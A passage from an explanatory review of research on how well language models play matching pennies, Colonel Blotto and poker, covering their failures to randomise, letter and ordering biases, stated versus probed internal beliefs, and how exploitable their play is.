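Goeree and Holt's subjects were economics students at the University of Virginia who played once for real money, with prizes of 40 cents to $3.20. The equilibrium probability of Top is one half in all three games. In the symmetric game, 48% of Row players chose Top and 48% of Column players chose Left, almost exactly as equilibrium predicts. When the large prize was $3.20, 96% of Row players chose Top. When it was 44 cents, just above the 40 cents they would get for failing to match, only 8% did. Goeree and Holt suggest that equilibrium may predict behavior correctly in symmetric games only by coincidence, because errors in either direction cost the same.

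Because 16% of Column players chose Left, students who chose Top earned 85 cents on average, while those who chose Bottom earned 74 cents. Choosing Top was therefore the best response to these opponents, even though a well-informed opponent could have exploited it.

Economists have tried to explain the human results with models in which people are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) found that such a model fits many of these games very well once it allows for risk aversion. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) reports that without such additions, a model with a single level of noise has trouble fitting both lopsided games at once.

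Similar percentages do not show that the models chose for the same reasons as the students. Gemini's training data may have included the students' results. In the games with a base prize of $100, Gemini's reasoning summaries mention Goeree or Holt in 42% of its replies as Row in the version with the middle prize and 27% in the version with the largest.

### Knowing the mix but choosing one action

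Reasoning made Qwen and Nemotron more predictable as Row. When the three open-weight models had to answer immediately, Qwen chose Top in 65% of its replies in the $80 game, Nemotron in 55% and Gemma in 97%. With reasoning, Qwen and Nemotron both chose it at least 97% of the time.

Foster read 68 randomly chosen replies, and all 28 from Gemma and Qwen had worked out the equilibrium correctly before settling on a single action. One Gemma reply described its equilibrium strategy as flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and picked Top. Several replies for the Column player chose Right because equilibrium gives Right the larger probability. This treats a 7/8 chance of Right as advice to play Right, which lets an opponent predict the move.

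Another problem is that Gemini made inconsistent predictions in the two roles, although each choice made sense given the prediction behind it. As Row, it usually expected Column to play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it expected Row to go for the large prize and so played Right every time. If Gemini played itself in the $80 game, Row would nearly always get $10, when Bottom would have paid $20. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in four other games. The models made mistakes by reasoning the wrong number of steps ahead, not by miscalculating the best response. They did much worse when they had to infer an opponent's depth of reasoning from its past moves than when the prompt described it.

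The models' choices also depended on details irrelevant to strategy. *Failure to Mix* (2025), an earlier study, reports that models which had considered the game-theoretic solution to an asymmetric matching pennies game rarely did so when the prompt framed a nearly identical game differently, and that their answers became erratic. In Foster's $20 game, where both actions are equally attractive, listing order determined almost every choice. As Row, Gemma chose the first action in the prompt in all 1,440 replies, Qwen in 1,432 and Nemotron in 1,438. The commercial models did so in 348 to 355 of 360.

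All six models still chose Top about half the time overall, as a fair coin would, because Foster listed each action first equally often. But an opponent who saw the prompt could have predicted nearly every move. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that a model can play close to equilibrium frequencies and still be systematically exploited, so these frequencies alone are not evidence of safety.

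### Carrying out a given mix

A model might fail in the game because it chooses the wrong probabilities or because it can't act on the right ones. To isolate the second problem, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes. He told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other otherwise, using nine probabilities from 1/100 to 99/100.

With reasoning and no tools, the models nearly always chose the more likely letter, even when told to pick it only two times in three. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma and Qwen chose it in all 3,840 of their replies, and Haiku and Gemini in all 960 of theirs. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, but following the instructions would have meant choosing it about 166 times. The written reasoning suggests that models often imagined the random draw. Nemotron's reasoning contained phrases such as "landed on" in 82%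 of its replies, but the imagined draws almost always favoured the more likely letter.

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve the problem. When Foster tried this with immediate answers from the open-weight models, it pushed their choices towards an even split, whatever the correct probability was. In the $80 game, Gemma's share of Left rose from 28% to 32%, further from the equilibrium share of 12.5%. In the task with stated probabilities, Gemma never chose the less likely letter at any usable temperature.

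Foster then had the models make ten decisions in a row and showed them their earlier choices. When told to choose each letter half the time, five of the six models came within a few percentage points of 50%, but they did it by alternating. They switched letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time, whereas a fair coin would switch half the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, but a fair coin would produce only about 12 such sequences out of 48.

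If a player alternated like this in matching pennies played for a penny a round, an opponent who could see the previous move would win 0.6 to 0.98 of a penny per round on average. This assumes that the models would also alternate against an opponent, because Foster tested histories only in the task without one. With unequal probabilities, the models did not alternate. Gemma and Qwen filled quotas, usually choosing a letter exactly three times in ten when told to choose it with probability one third. The other four kept choosing the likelier letter almost every time.

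### An external randomiser

In another condition, the models could request a random number between 0 and 1. They decided how to use it and which letter to answer with. When the prompt stated the probabilities, the models requested a number almost every time, and the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. Sampling error alone would produce a gap of 1.3 points for the open-weight models and 2.5 for the commercial ones.

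Results in the game were mixed because the models had to decide for themselves when to randomise. Haiku requested a random number in 2,139 of its 2,160 game decisions, and its choices became statistically indistinguishable from equilibrium. Gemma requested one in 98% of its decisions in the $20 game, where its two actions looked equally good, but in only 7% when the large prize was $40 or $80. It still chose Top 99% of the time in the $80 game. Gemini's requests fell from 100% of its decisions in the $20 game to 38% in the $80 game.

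Nemotron used the random number generator in 94% of its decisions in the $40 and $80 games. It played close to 50/50 as Row, but as Column in the $80 game it chose Left 31% of the time, compared with 12.5% in equilibrium. The generator corrects errors in carrying out a mixed strategy, so the errors that remain, like this one, come mostly from choosing the wrong probabilities.

### What an informed opponent would earn

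We can use these percentages to calculate how much an opponent would gain in the $80 game by knowing how often each model chooses each action. If the model is Row and plays Top with probability t above one half, Column should always play Right, which earns an average of 10 + 10t dollars, compared with $15 in equilibrium. Against Haiku without the tool, t is 0.95, so Column averages $19.50, a gain of 30%. If the model is Column and plays Left with probability q, the opponent can average the larger of 10 + 70q and 20 − 10q dollars, compared with $18.75 in equilibrium. The table gives the gains for all six models as percentages of the opponent's equilibrium earnings.

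| Model | Model as Row, no tool | Model as Row, with tool | Model as Column, no tool | Model as Column, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 30 | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32 | 6 | 40 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33 | 19 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 33 | 33 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 33 | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 31 | 2 | 128 | 68 |

An opponent can gain at most 33% from a Row player in this game, and all six models gave up nearly that much without the tool. Some of the smallest gains may be sampling error.

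A model's loss can be much larger or smaller than its opponent's gain. Gemini, as Column, always played Right. Its opponent would gain only 7% by playing Bottom, but Gemini would earn $10 instead of $15. Nemotron, as Column, chose Left 47% of the time. An opponent who always played Top would more than double their earnings, yet Nemotron would average $15.31, slightly more than in equilibrium. But if the opponent also knew which action the prompt listed first, they could predict most of Nemotron's moves, and Nemotron would average less than $11.

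In the $20 game, the gain and the loss are equal, and an opponent who predicts every move earns $20 instead of $15, or 33% more. This corresponds to the highest possible exploitability, 1, in matching pennies for a penny. On the same scale, the player from the first section who shows heads 70% of the time would let an opponent earn 13% more.

Foster also measured how well an opponent would do with only a few observations. He randomly split each prompt's replies in half, used one half to choose the opponent's action and calculated its earnings against the other. The opponent saw five replies per prompt from the commercial models and 20 from the open-weight models. Without the randomiser, the opponent's average gain over all the games and both roles was 16% against Gemini, 21% to 26% against Qwen, Luna, Gemma and Haiku, and 56% against Nemotron.

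With the randomiser, the gains fell to 4% against Qwen, 7% against Gemini, 11% against Gemma and 14% against Nemotron. The gains against Haiku and Luna were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both models may still be exploitable, because Foster's upper bounds on the gain for an opponent who knows their exact probabilities are 14% against Haiku and 19% against Luna. He also designed this analysis after reading the replies.

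### One bias shared by many users

Each reply in these experiments came from a separate conversation, so Foster treats replies to the same prompt as if they came from different users' agents. An opponent could therefore collect five observations by playing five users once each instead of one user repeatedly, provided that the users' agents run the same model with similar prompts and settings.

Without the randomiser, two copies of a model playing Row under the same prompt made the same choice at least 90% of the time in every version, except for Gemini in the $40 game. Two players tossing fair coins would do so half the time. With access to the randomiser, the rate fell to about 50% for Haiku, Luna and Nemotron, but Gemma's copies still made the same choice 98% of the time in the $80 game.

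Foster argues that this makes a popular model's habits more valuable to learn. As more people delegate decisions to the same model, opponents have more chances to observe it and more targets once they find a weakness. A user may never face the same opponent twice and still lose to one who learned from other people's agents. Whether this happens in practice is unknown, because Foster's opponent is a calculation on recorded replies. He leaves open whether the biases persist across deployments and whether adaptive opponents would find them.

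He recommends that users who know the right probabilities state them in the prompt and supply a random number generator. If users leave the probabilities to the model, an audit of how often it makes each choice could at least detect a problem before deployment.

### The Colonel Blotto tournament

Colonel Blotto is also a game of simultaneous choice, but each player has a vast number of possible actions instead of the two in matching pennies. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran three tournaments of an election version in *Not Yet*. Two candidates each divide up to 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate who makes more trips to a state wins it, and the one who wins more states wins the match and 1 point. Ties are worth half.

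Each entry was a single allocation of trips and played every other entry once. The first tournament had 205 entries from people. The second had 207 from people and one from each of several language models. The third had 207 from people and 207 from 26 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Entries were due in November 2025, so these models are older than Foster's.

People took all of the top ten places in every tournament. In the third, they won an average of 4.63 states per match, compared with 4.37 for the models. The best entry scored 357 points out of a possible 413. Gemini 2.5 Pro's entries averaged 294 points, Grok 4's 291, GPT-5's 277, o3's 268 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 178. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 67.

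The average human entry scored about 238 points, compared with 175 for the average model entry. The human figure comes from subtracting the models' points from all the points available, since each match awards one point in total. The claim in the paper's subtitle that humans outperform language models is true on average but not of every model, because the four best models beat the average human entry, though not the best human entries.

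The models spread their trips more evenly than people did. An even split gives 11 trips to eight of the states and 12 to the ninth. In the third tournament, 27% of the models' entries had only one state with more than 11 trips, as in an even split, compared with 7% of people's. Nearly half of the people concentrated on exactly five states, the smallest number that wins a match, but only 19% of the models' entries did.

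The models also favoured numbers ending in 1, which made up 43% of the numbers in their entries, compared with 18.5% in people's. By contrast, the entry that won the first two tournaments was 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5, 13. Its 21s beat any opponent who stops at 20, and its small numbers win states where opponents make only one or two trips.

An allocation's results depended on the other entries. Human entries with seven strong states won an average of 4.47 states per match in the first tournament and 5.58 in the third. Many opponents in the third tournament split their trips almost evenly, and an entry with 14 trips in each of seven states beats an even split by seven states to two.

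A tournament score is therefore not a security level, and here the two differ greatly. The winner of the third tournament allocated its trips as 2, 22, 3, 14, 22, 17, 15, 4, 1. An opponent who knew this could play 3, 23, 4, 15, 0, 18, 16, 5, 2 and win eight of the nine states with 14 trips to spare. An opponent can beat any fixed allocation the same way, by skipping the state with the most trips and exceeding the allocation by one trip in each of the others. This never takes more than 96 trips.

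Every entry in the tournament therefore has a security level of 0 points. The security value is half a point, because both sides have the same options and a suitable random mix of allocations can guarantee an even match. Every entry's exploitability is thus 1/2, the highest possible in this game. A model that gives a different allocation each time may be much harder to exploit than any one of its entries. To measure that, Dagaev and colleagues would have needed to estimate how often each model produces each allocation, but most models had fewer than ten entries.

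## Small poker games, and why models misplay them

Matching pennies and Colonel Blotto end after one simultaneous choice. In poker, players act in turn with hidden cards, so every check or bet gives the opponent some information, and a good player keeps updating the odds of what the opponent holds. Kuhn and Leduc poker are small enough that a program can calculate the correct odds and the value of each action at every decision. Researchers can use these calculations to find which decisions a language model gets wrong, which its total winnings don't show.

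### Scoring every decision

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) scored Qwen2.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Mistral Nemo 12B this way. All three are small models from 2024, and none is a reasoning model (one trained to write out its reasoning before it answers).

Each model played 10,000 hands against each of four opponents in five two-player zero-sum games. The games were Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's dice with one die per player, four-card Goofspiel (in which players bid cards for prizes), and Dark Hex on a 2×2 board (in which players cannot see each other's pieces). One opponent always bet, one had learned by playing against itself, one followed a near-perfect equilibrium policy, and one played a best response to that policy where it could. The models made about 1.2 million decisions in total.

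The equilibrium policy was also the reference for scoring. It came from CFR+, an algorithm that plays a game against itself many times and shifts towards actions that would have earned it more. The policy's exploitability is at most 0.013% of the largest payoff in each game.

At each decision, the researchers asked the model for an action. In a separate request that did not show the action, they asked for the probability of each card the opponent might hold. They could then check how far the model's stated probabilities were from the correct ones for an opponent who plays the reference policy, and whether the model's action was the best one given its stated probabilities.

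Regret, the loss at a decision, is measured against the reference policy instead of the model's belief. It is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action the model took, assuming that the opponent plays the reference policy and the rest of the hand follows it too. The study also scores other things, such as whether a model's choices change when the researchers rename the actions or multiply all the payoffs.

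### One decision in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is simple enough to work out these scores by hand. Suppose the first player holds the queen and checks, and the reference opponent bets. Before the bet, the opponent was equally likely to hold the jack or the king. After a check, the opponent always bets with the king but bets with the jack only a third of the time, so the king is now three times as likely as the jack, with probability 3/4.

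Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, for an average of 2 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = −1. Folding also loses one chip, so both actions have a regret of 0.

Suppose a model still gives each card a probability of one half, as if the bet revealed nothing, and then folds. Its stated belief is off by 0.25, the probability that would have to move from the jack to the king. If that belief were right, calling would average 0 and folding −1, so the fold also contradicts the belief. Against the reference opponent, however, folding does no worse than calling, so the decision shows no measured loss despite both errors.

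The belief would have been exactly right against the opponent who always bets, because that opponent's bets reveal nothing. The scoring still counts it as an error because it compares every belief with the one that would be correct against the reference. In the main experiment, the models had no record of earlier hands, so they could not have learned which opponent they faced.

The models treated bets much as in this example. At decisions after the first in a Kuhn hand, Qwen's stated beliefs were off by 0.50 on average, the same error it would have made by repeating the odds from the start of the hand. OLMo and Mistral were off by 0.42 and 0.46, but would have been off by only 0.38 and 0.36 if they had repeated the starting odds.

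In their stated beliefs, all three models sometimes gave a positive probability to a rank the opponent couldn't hold. Leduc poker has two cards of each rank, and halfway through the hand the players see one shared card. If a player's own card matches it, the opponent can't have that rank. The prompt explained this and told the model to give such a rank a probability of 0. Beliefs that put probability on the wrong set of cards made up 5% to 10% of the stated beliefs in Leduc, and nearly all of them came from this situation.

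### Error rates and their size

Kingston and colleagues count a decision as good if its value is within 0.01 payoff units of the best action's. The table shows the share of good decisions and the share in which the model ignored its situation. To find the second share, the researchers grouped each model's decisions by seat and legal actions. If the model took the same action throughout a group, whatever its cards and the earlier betting, they counted every decision in that group as ignoring the situation. The ranges cover the four opponents.

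| Game | Model | Good decisions | Decisions that ignored the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | Qwen | 78% | 0% |
| Kuhn poker | OLMo | 83% | 100% |
| Kuhn poker | Mistral | 80% | 0–37% |
| Leduc poker | Qwen | 88% | 0–21% |
| Leduc poker | OLMo | 83% | 63–100% |
| Leduc poker | Mistral | 88% | 100% |
| Liar's dice | Qwen | 68% | 24–28% |
| Liar's dice | OLMo | 45% | 26–39% |
| Liar's dice | Mistral | 57% | 60–64% |

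In Kuhn poker, the model that made the most good decisions ignored its card. Mistral likewise tied for first in Leduc while ignoring its cards completely. One reason is that many decisions in these games count as good whichever action the model picks. For example, in three of the first player's six information sets in Kuhn poker, both actions are equally good against the reference opponent.

Regret better shows how large the errors are. Averaged over all five games, a random player has about 0.32 payoff units more regret per decision than the reference. Qwen closed 50% of that gap and Mistral 31%, while OLMo did slightly worse than random play. OLMo's average regret was higher than the random player's in 11 of the 20 pairings of game and opponent, compared with 6 for Mistral and 1 for Qwen. Payoffs differ between games, so these averages are only a rough guide.

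These results apply to one prompt and one setting. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely reply. At a temperature of 0.2, the share of OLMo's Kuhn decisions that ignored the situation fell from 100% to 0%. OLMo did not necessarily start playing its cards well, because a single stray reply can remove a whole group of decisions from the count. An earlier version of the prompt nearly reversed the result in Kuhn poker, with Mistral ignoring its situation in every decision and OLMo in at most 37%.

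### Why regret is not exploitability

Kingston and colleagues report exploitability for the reference policy but not for any model. Regret can't replace it, because regret measures what a decision loses against one particular opponent that doesn't adapt to exploit the model, while exploitability measures losses against the most damaging opponent.

OLMo's play in Kuhn poker shows how large the difference can be. As first player, it checked every hand and folded to every bet, even with the king. The game software treats checking and folding as one action, "pass", and OLMo took the same action every time. That action must have been "pass", because the first player gets a second decision only after checking, and OLMo made 11,132 second decisions.

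Against the reference opponent, this policy averages −2/9 of a chip per hand, which is 1/6 of a chip worse than perfect play. The entire difference comes from hands where OLMo holds the king and folds to the opponent's bluff with the jack. Folding loses one chip and calling would win two, so each of these folds gives up three chips, but the situation comes up only once in 18 hands.

An opponent who bets after every check wins one chip from OLMo in every hand. The policy's security level is therefore −1, and its exploitability is 1 − 1/18, or 17/18 of a chip per hand. That is nearly six times the extra amount it loses to the reference opponent compared with perfect play, and 2.6 times the exploitability of a first player who acts at random.

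Most of the extra loss comes from OLMo folding the king more often, because this opponent bets whenever OLMo holds it, in one hand in three, while the reference opponent bets into it in only one hand in 18. The other two sevenths come from folds that have no regret. Folding the queen is no worse than calling when the opponent bluffs with one jack in three. But if the first player folds every queen, the opponent should bluff with every jack, and each bluff then wins the pot. Regret is calculated one decision at a time against a fixed opponent, so it leaves out what the player loses when the opponent responds to the folds by bluffing more often.

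The error can also go the other way. A model that departs from the reference to exploit a weak opponent may win more chips while its regret rises.

Kingston and colleagues don't rank situations by how much the models lost in them, so it isn't known whether a few decisions account for most of the loss in the larger games. They recorded the probability each model gave to each legal action, which is what is needed to calculate exploitability wherever the models' play reached every situation. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of programs that learn to exploit weak poker players, reports exploitability in Kuhn poker as the exact average winnings of a best response to each opponent, but its opponents are simple hand-made policies, not language models.

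### Stated beliefs and internal beliefs

A model that folds a king to a bluff may have misjudged the odds, or it may have judged them well and not acted on them. Kingston and colleagues' scores suggest that both problems occur. Across all the games, the models' stated beliefs differed from the correct ones by 0.25 to 0.29, while repeating the odds from the start of the hand would have reduced the error to between 0.17 and 0.18. Qwen chose the best action given its own stated belief 56% of the time, compared with 38% for random choice. The corresponding figures were 46% and 39% for Mistral, and 35% and 36% for OLMo.

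Part of this inconsistency may come from the prompts. The belief prompt described an opponent who can't be exploited, but the action prompt didn't describe the opponent, so a model's two answers could have been about different opponents. The odds a model gives also may not be the ones that influence its action.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) examined the models' internals to separate these possibilities. They split play into what a model observes, what it infers about the hidden part of the game, and what it does. They tested Llama 3.1 70B (2024), Qwen3 32B (2025) and gpt-oss 20B (2025), and prompted the models to reply with the action alone, which left no room for written reasoning.

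The simplest game was a matrix game with two actions, A and B, played for up to 30 rounds against an opponent that chose between them with fixed probabilities. The model was given the payoffs and the record of play but not the probabilities. The second game was a larger version of Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and three rounds of betting. The third was The Chameleon, a party game in which every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, such as "steam" for the industrial revolution, and then the group votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins by escaping the vote or by guessing the word after being caught.

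A language model processes a prompt through many layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers. The researchers recorded the numbers from a middle layer just before the model chose its action. They then fitted a linear formula, called a probe, that uses these numbers to predict a hidden fact about the game, such as the opponent's probability of playing A. They tested each probe on games that were not used to fit it. They call the probe's prediction the model's internal belief, meaning only that the information is present and easy to extract, not that the model uses it. To get the model's stated belief, they asked it the same question in words.

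Internal beliefs were more accurate than stated ones for four of the five hidden facts:

- the opponent's action probabilities in the matrix game
- the equilibrium of a zero-sum matrix game
- an opponent's card in poker
- the identity of the chameleon

The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method than a fitted probe.

To check whether the probe was doing the inference itself, the researchers fitted the same kind of formula directly to the payoffs and moves in the matrix games. It predicted the opponent's action probabilities almost as well as the probe did, as expected, since these can be estimated by counting moves. But it did no better than chance at predicting the equilibrium or which of two described types the opponent belonged to, while the probe did much better than chance at both. For at least these two, the model's layers had computed something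 that could not simply be read off the prompt.

If a model's internal beliefs are more accurate than its stated ones, asking the model for its odds can make it look worse informed than it is. This may partly explain the poor belief scores that Kingston and colleagues reported. But the models they tested were much smaller, and nobody has probed them.

### Where internal beliefs go wrong

The models' internal beliefs became less accurate when the inference took more steps. In the easiest task, the prompt said how often each of two opponent types plays A, and the two larger models' accuracy at identifying the type was above 75%. When each type had separate probabilities for "blue" and "red" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. When the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out the equilibrium first, accuracy was sometimes close to chance.

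The models also reacted less and less to new evidence. If one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and the other plays it 63% of the time, then each time the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the second type should be multiplied by 63/28, or 2.25. The internal beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B changed by about the right amount in the early rounds but by too little later. By round 10 of the matrix games, the correlation between the actual changes and the correct ones was less than half its initial value.

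An opponent might use this by behaving one way at first and then changing. Sobotka and colleagues suggest a similar plan because they found that a probe can recover the opponent's first and latest moves more easily than those in between. They did not build an opponent to try it, so how much it could win is unknown.

More accurate beliefs did not always come with better actions. In a version of the task where the prompt always included the payoffs, Llama chose the best action 94% of the time in the condition where its internal belief about the opponent's type was least accurate, and Qwen3 did so 86% of the time. The models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out its type.

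### From belief to action

In one of the zero-sum payoff tables that Sobotka and colleagues print, the model earns these points:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Model plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

If the model expects the opponent to play A 28% of the time, then A is worth 0.28 × 3.7 + 0.72 × 9.1 = 7.59 points on average, and B is worth 5.40. The model should play A. If it tosses a coin instead, it averages 6.50 and gives up 1.09 points a round.

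The researchers made this comparison in 1,000 games with random payoffs. They calculated the best action given each model's internal belief and compared its payoff with what the model's own choice probabilities would earn. The calculated action earned more in about 95% of games, but this figure may exaggerate the problem because it counts every game in which a model gives the worse action even a 1% chance. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's own play covered only 34.4% of the distance from random to perfect play, and acting on its internal belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. The models also earned less than they would have by acting on their stated beliefs.

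This is the belief–action gap, and *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* describes a similar gap between knowing and doing in larger poker games.

The comparison shows that the models had enough information to do better, but not why they failed to use it. To test whether internal beliefs influence actions, the researchers used steering, which changes the beliefs directly. The probe identifies a direction in the layer's numbers that corresponds to a belief, such as that the opponent plays A more often. Adding a multiple of that direction while the model processes the prompt should make it act as if it faced such an opponent. The researchers then checked whether the model's choice probabilities moved closer to those it had when it actually faced one.

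In the matrix games, steering moved the choices in the right direction in about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was about 50%. Internal beliefs therefore had only a little influence on actions. Writing the internal belief into the prompt changed the models' choices far more, but didn't reliably raise their payoffs either.

Weak steering has at least two explanations. The model may hold an accurate belief and fail to act on it, or its action may depend on a more complex internal pattern that the probe only partly captures. The information was still recoverable in the late layers, where the choice of action takes shape. The researchers leave open where the process breaks down.

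The payoff comparison covers only the matrix games, where the relevant belief is little more than a count of the opponent's past moves. It doesn't show that Llama would play poker well if it acted on its internal beliefs, since in poker, errors in those beliefs may be a larger problem than the failure to act on them.

A belief–action gap measures missed winnings against an opponent who never adapts, so it also differs from exploitability. In the game above, a model that always plays A earns 7.59 points a round against the expected opponent and has no gap. But if the opponent switches to A, the model earns only 3.7. A model that plays A about 44% of the time earns 6.37, the security value, whatever the opponent does. It would have a gap of 1.22 against the expected opponent but an exploitability of 0.

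### A preference for one letter

One cause of the gap does make a model exploitable. Llama often gave action A a probability above 0.9 when A was best given the model's internal belief, but when B was best, the probability it gave B was much lower on average and varied widely from game to game.

Sobotka and colleagues first described this as a bias towards the first action in the list. When they repeated the experiment with B listed first, the extra probability stayed with the letter A, so they now call it an action-letter bias. Stating the internal belief in the prompt reduced it considerably.

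Kingston and colleagues also found that their models' choices followed action names more than list positions. When the researchers reversed the list of actions, the models kept the same action in 71% to 87% of the situations where the comparison was informative, and switched to the action now in the original position in only 2% to 16%. In liar's dice, however, reversing the list of bids often led OLMo and Mistral to a bid that matched neither the old action nor the old position.

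In Foster's experiments with newer models, described in the previous section, the listing order instead determined nearly every choice when both actions were equally attractive. Which superficial feature matters seems to depend on the model and the prompt, so researchers have to vary both the letters and the order to find a bias.

An opponent who knows the bias and how the prompt labels the actions can predict the model's moves without knowing anything about its reasoning. If the labels change at random from game to game and the opponent can't see them, the bias doesn't help the opponent predict moves.

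### Whether reasoning closes the gap

Sobotka and colleagues also tested three commercial models: GPT-5 (August 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini (both early 2026). They repeated only the parts of their study that don't require access to a model's layers. All the models except GPT-5.4 mini reasoned in writing before answering.

GPT-5.4 mini played 300 two-player matrix games with random payoffs. In 8.5% of games with two actions, it would have had a higher expected payoff if it had acted on its own stated belief. The share rose to 28.1% in games with three actions. These percentages don't measure how much higher the payoff would have been.

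Written reasoning helped with the other weaknesses. In almost all tests, the two reasoning models stated more accurate beliefs. They identified the opponent's type more often in the two-step task than in the one-step task, while GPT-5.4 mini got worse with each step, as the open models had. The reasoning models' response to new evidence still weakened over the rounds, but more slowly. The letter bias mostly disappeared, although GPT-5.4 mini still had its own bias towards B. Before choosing, Claude wrote down in its reasoning what it expected the opponent to do, which may be why its choices fitted its beliefs better.

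The payoff comparison covers only GPT-5.4 mini, so it doesn't show whether reasoning models still lose payoff by not acting on their beliefs. The commercial models couldn't be probed, so the accuracy of their internal beliefs is unknown.

Shadarevian and colleagues' results suggest that newer models make few costly errors in small card games but still seldom randomise where equilibrium requires it. Closing the belief–action gap would not fix this, because a player who always takes the best action given its belief has no reason to randomise unless two actions are exactly equal in value, and even then it may take the same one every time. In the queen example, calling and folding are equal against the reference opponent, so a model with perfect beliefs could fold every queen without contradicting those beliefs, and an opponent who noticed could bluff with every jack.

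Existing methods are enough to measure how exploitable a reasoning model is in Kuhn poker. The game has only twelve information sets, so collecting a thousand answers at each would take 12,000 requests. A program could then calculate the best response exactly, and the result would be a single number that reflects the model's beliefs, how it uses them and its failure to randomise.

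## Hold'em poker against solvers and strong programs

Texas hold'em, the best-known form of poker, is a far larger game than Kuhn or Leduc poker. Each player gets two private cards from a full deck, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then reveals three shared cards together, then a fourth, then a fifth, with another round of betting after each step. Players who have not folded make the best five-card hand they can from their two cards and the five shared ones.

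In the two-player version that researchers use, one player must put in 50 chips (the small blind) and the other 100 (the big blind) before seeing any cards. They swap these roles every hand. Limit hold'em fixes the size of each bet. In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any amount up to their whole stack, which researchers usually reset to 200 big blinds before each hand.

### Too large for an exact answer

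No-limit hold'em is enormous because players can choose their bet sizes freely. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) puts its game tree at more than 10^164 nodes. The largest games in which Rudolph and colleagues computed exact exploitability had about 27 million information sets. No computer can visit every situation in no-limit hold'em, so nobody can find a best response by working backwards through the game tree.

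The calculation would also need the probability of each action a language model might take in every situation. A match of 5,000 hands usually records only one decision in each situation it reaches, and most of those situations will never come up again.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The strongest poker programs approximate an equilibrium instead. Most build on counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm from 2007 that plays a game against itself over many passes. On each pass, it calculates a regret for every action a at every information set I:

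r(I, a) = v(I, a) − v(I)

Here v(I, a) is the payoff from taking action a, summed over the positions in I, with each position weighted by the probability that the cards and the opponent's moves lead there. The player's own earlier moves don't count towards this probability, which is why the regret is "counterfactual". The second term, v(I), is the same sum for the mixture of actions the player currently uses. The program adds up each action's regrets over all the passes so far. On the next pass, it plays only the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. If no total is positive, it plays all the actions equally often.

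Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds the queen, has checked and now faces a bet. On the first pass, both players choose every action half the time. The first player has the queen against the jack in one-sixth of deals and against the king in another sixth. The opponent bets half the time with either card, so each position has a weight of 1/12. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, so its value is 0. Folding loses one chip in either position, so its value is −1/6. Choosing each action half the time is worth −1/12. The regret is +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, so on the second pass this player always calls.

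The second player goes through the same process. When the second player holds the jack and the first player checks, bluffing loses half a chip on average against random play, while checking always loses one chip. On the second pass, the second player therefore always bluffs with the jack, although the equilibrium policy bluffs only one time in three. Single passes overshoot like this, but the average of their policies approaches the equilibrium. The NashConv of the average policies is at most the sum of the largest total regrets at each information set, divided by the number of passes. This limit shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of passes.

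No-limit hold'em is too large even for this, so programs first simplify it, for example by treating similar hands as identical and considering only a few bet sizes. Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, works this way. Other programs also recalculate the rest of the hand during play. Libratus, which beat top professionals, needed more than 15 million core-hours of computation, according to Li and colleagues. None of these programs plays an exact equilibrium, and nobody can compute how far their play is from one.

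### What a loss shows

Two-player hold'em has a security value of 0 because the players swap seats every hand. So if a model loses an average of L per hand to some opponent, its exploitability is at least L.

An agent that always folds shows how far this lower bound can be from the true figure. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), such an agent lost 64.6 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates equilibrium play. A best response would raise and win one big blind whenever it acts first, and would win half a big blind whenever the agent acts first and folds. That averages 75 big blinds per 100 hands, which is the agent's exact exploitability. GTO Wizard AI won less because it sometimes folded first or let the hand reach a showdown.

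The gap can be much larger for players who make more sensible decisions. Provost and colleagues distinguish two types of mistake. An "EV mistake" is an action that earns less than the best available one against a perfect opponent. A "frequency mistake" is taking an action from the equilibrium mixture too often or too rarely. Against an equilibrium player, the model loses expected value with every EV mistake but none with a frequency mistake.

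For example, suppose the pot holds 20 big blinds on the last betting round. The player about to act has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and can bet 20 or check. The opponent has a hand that beats only the worthless one. In equilibrium, the player always bets the unbeatable hand and bluffs with the worthless one half the time, and the opponent calls half the bets.

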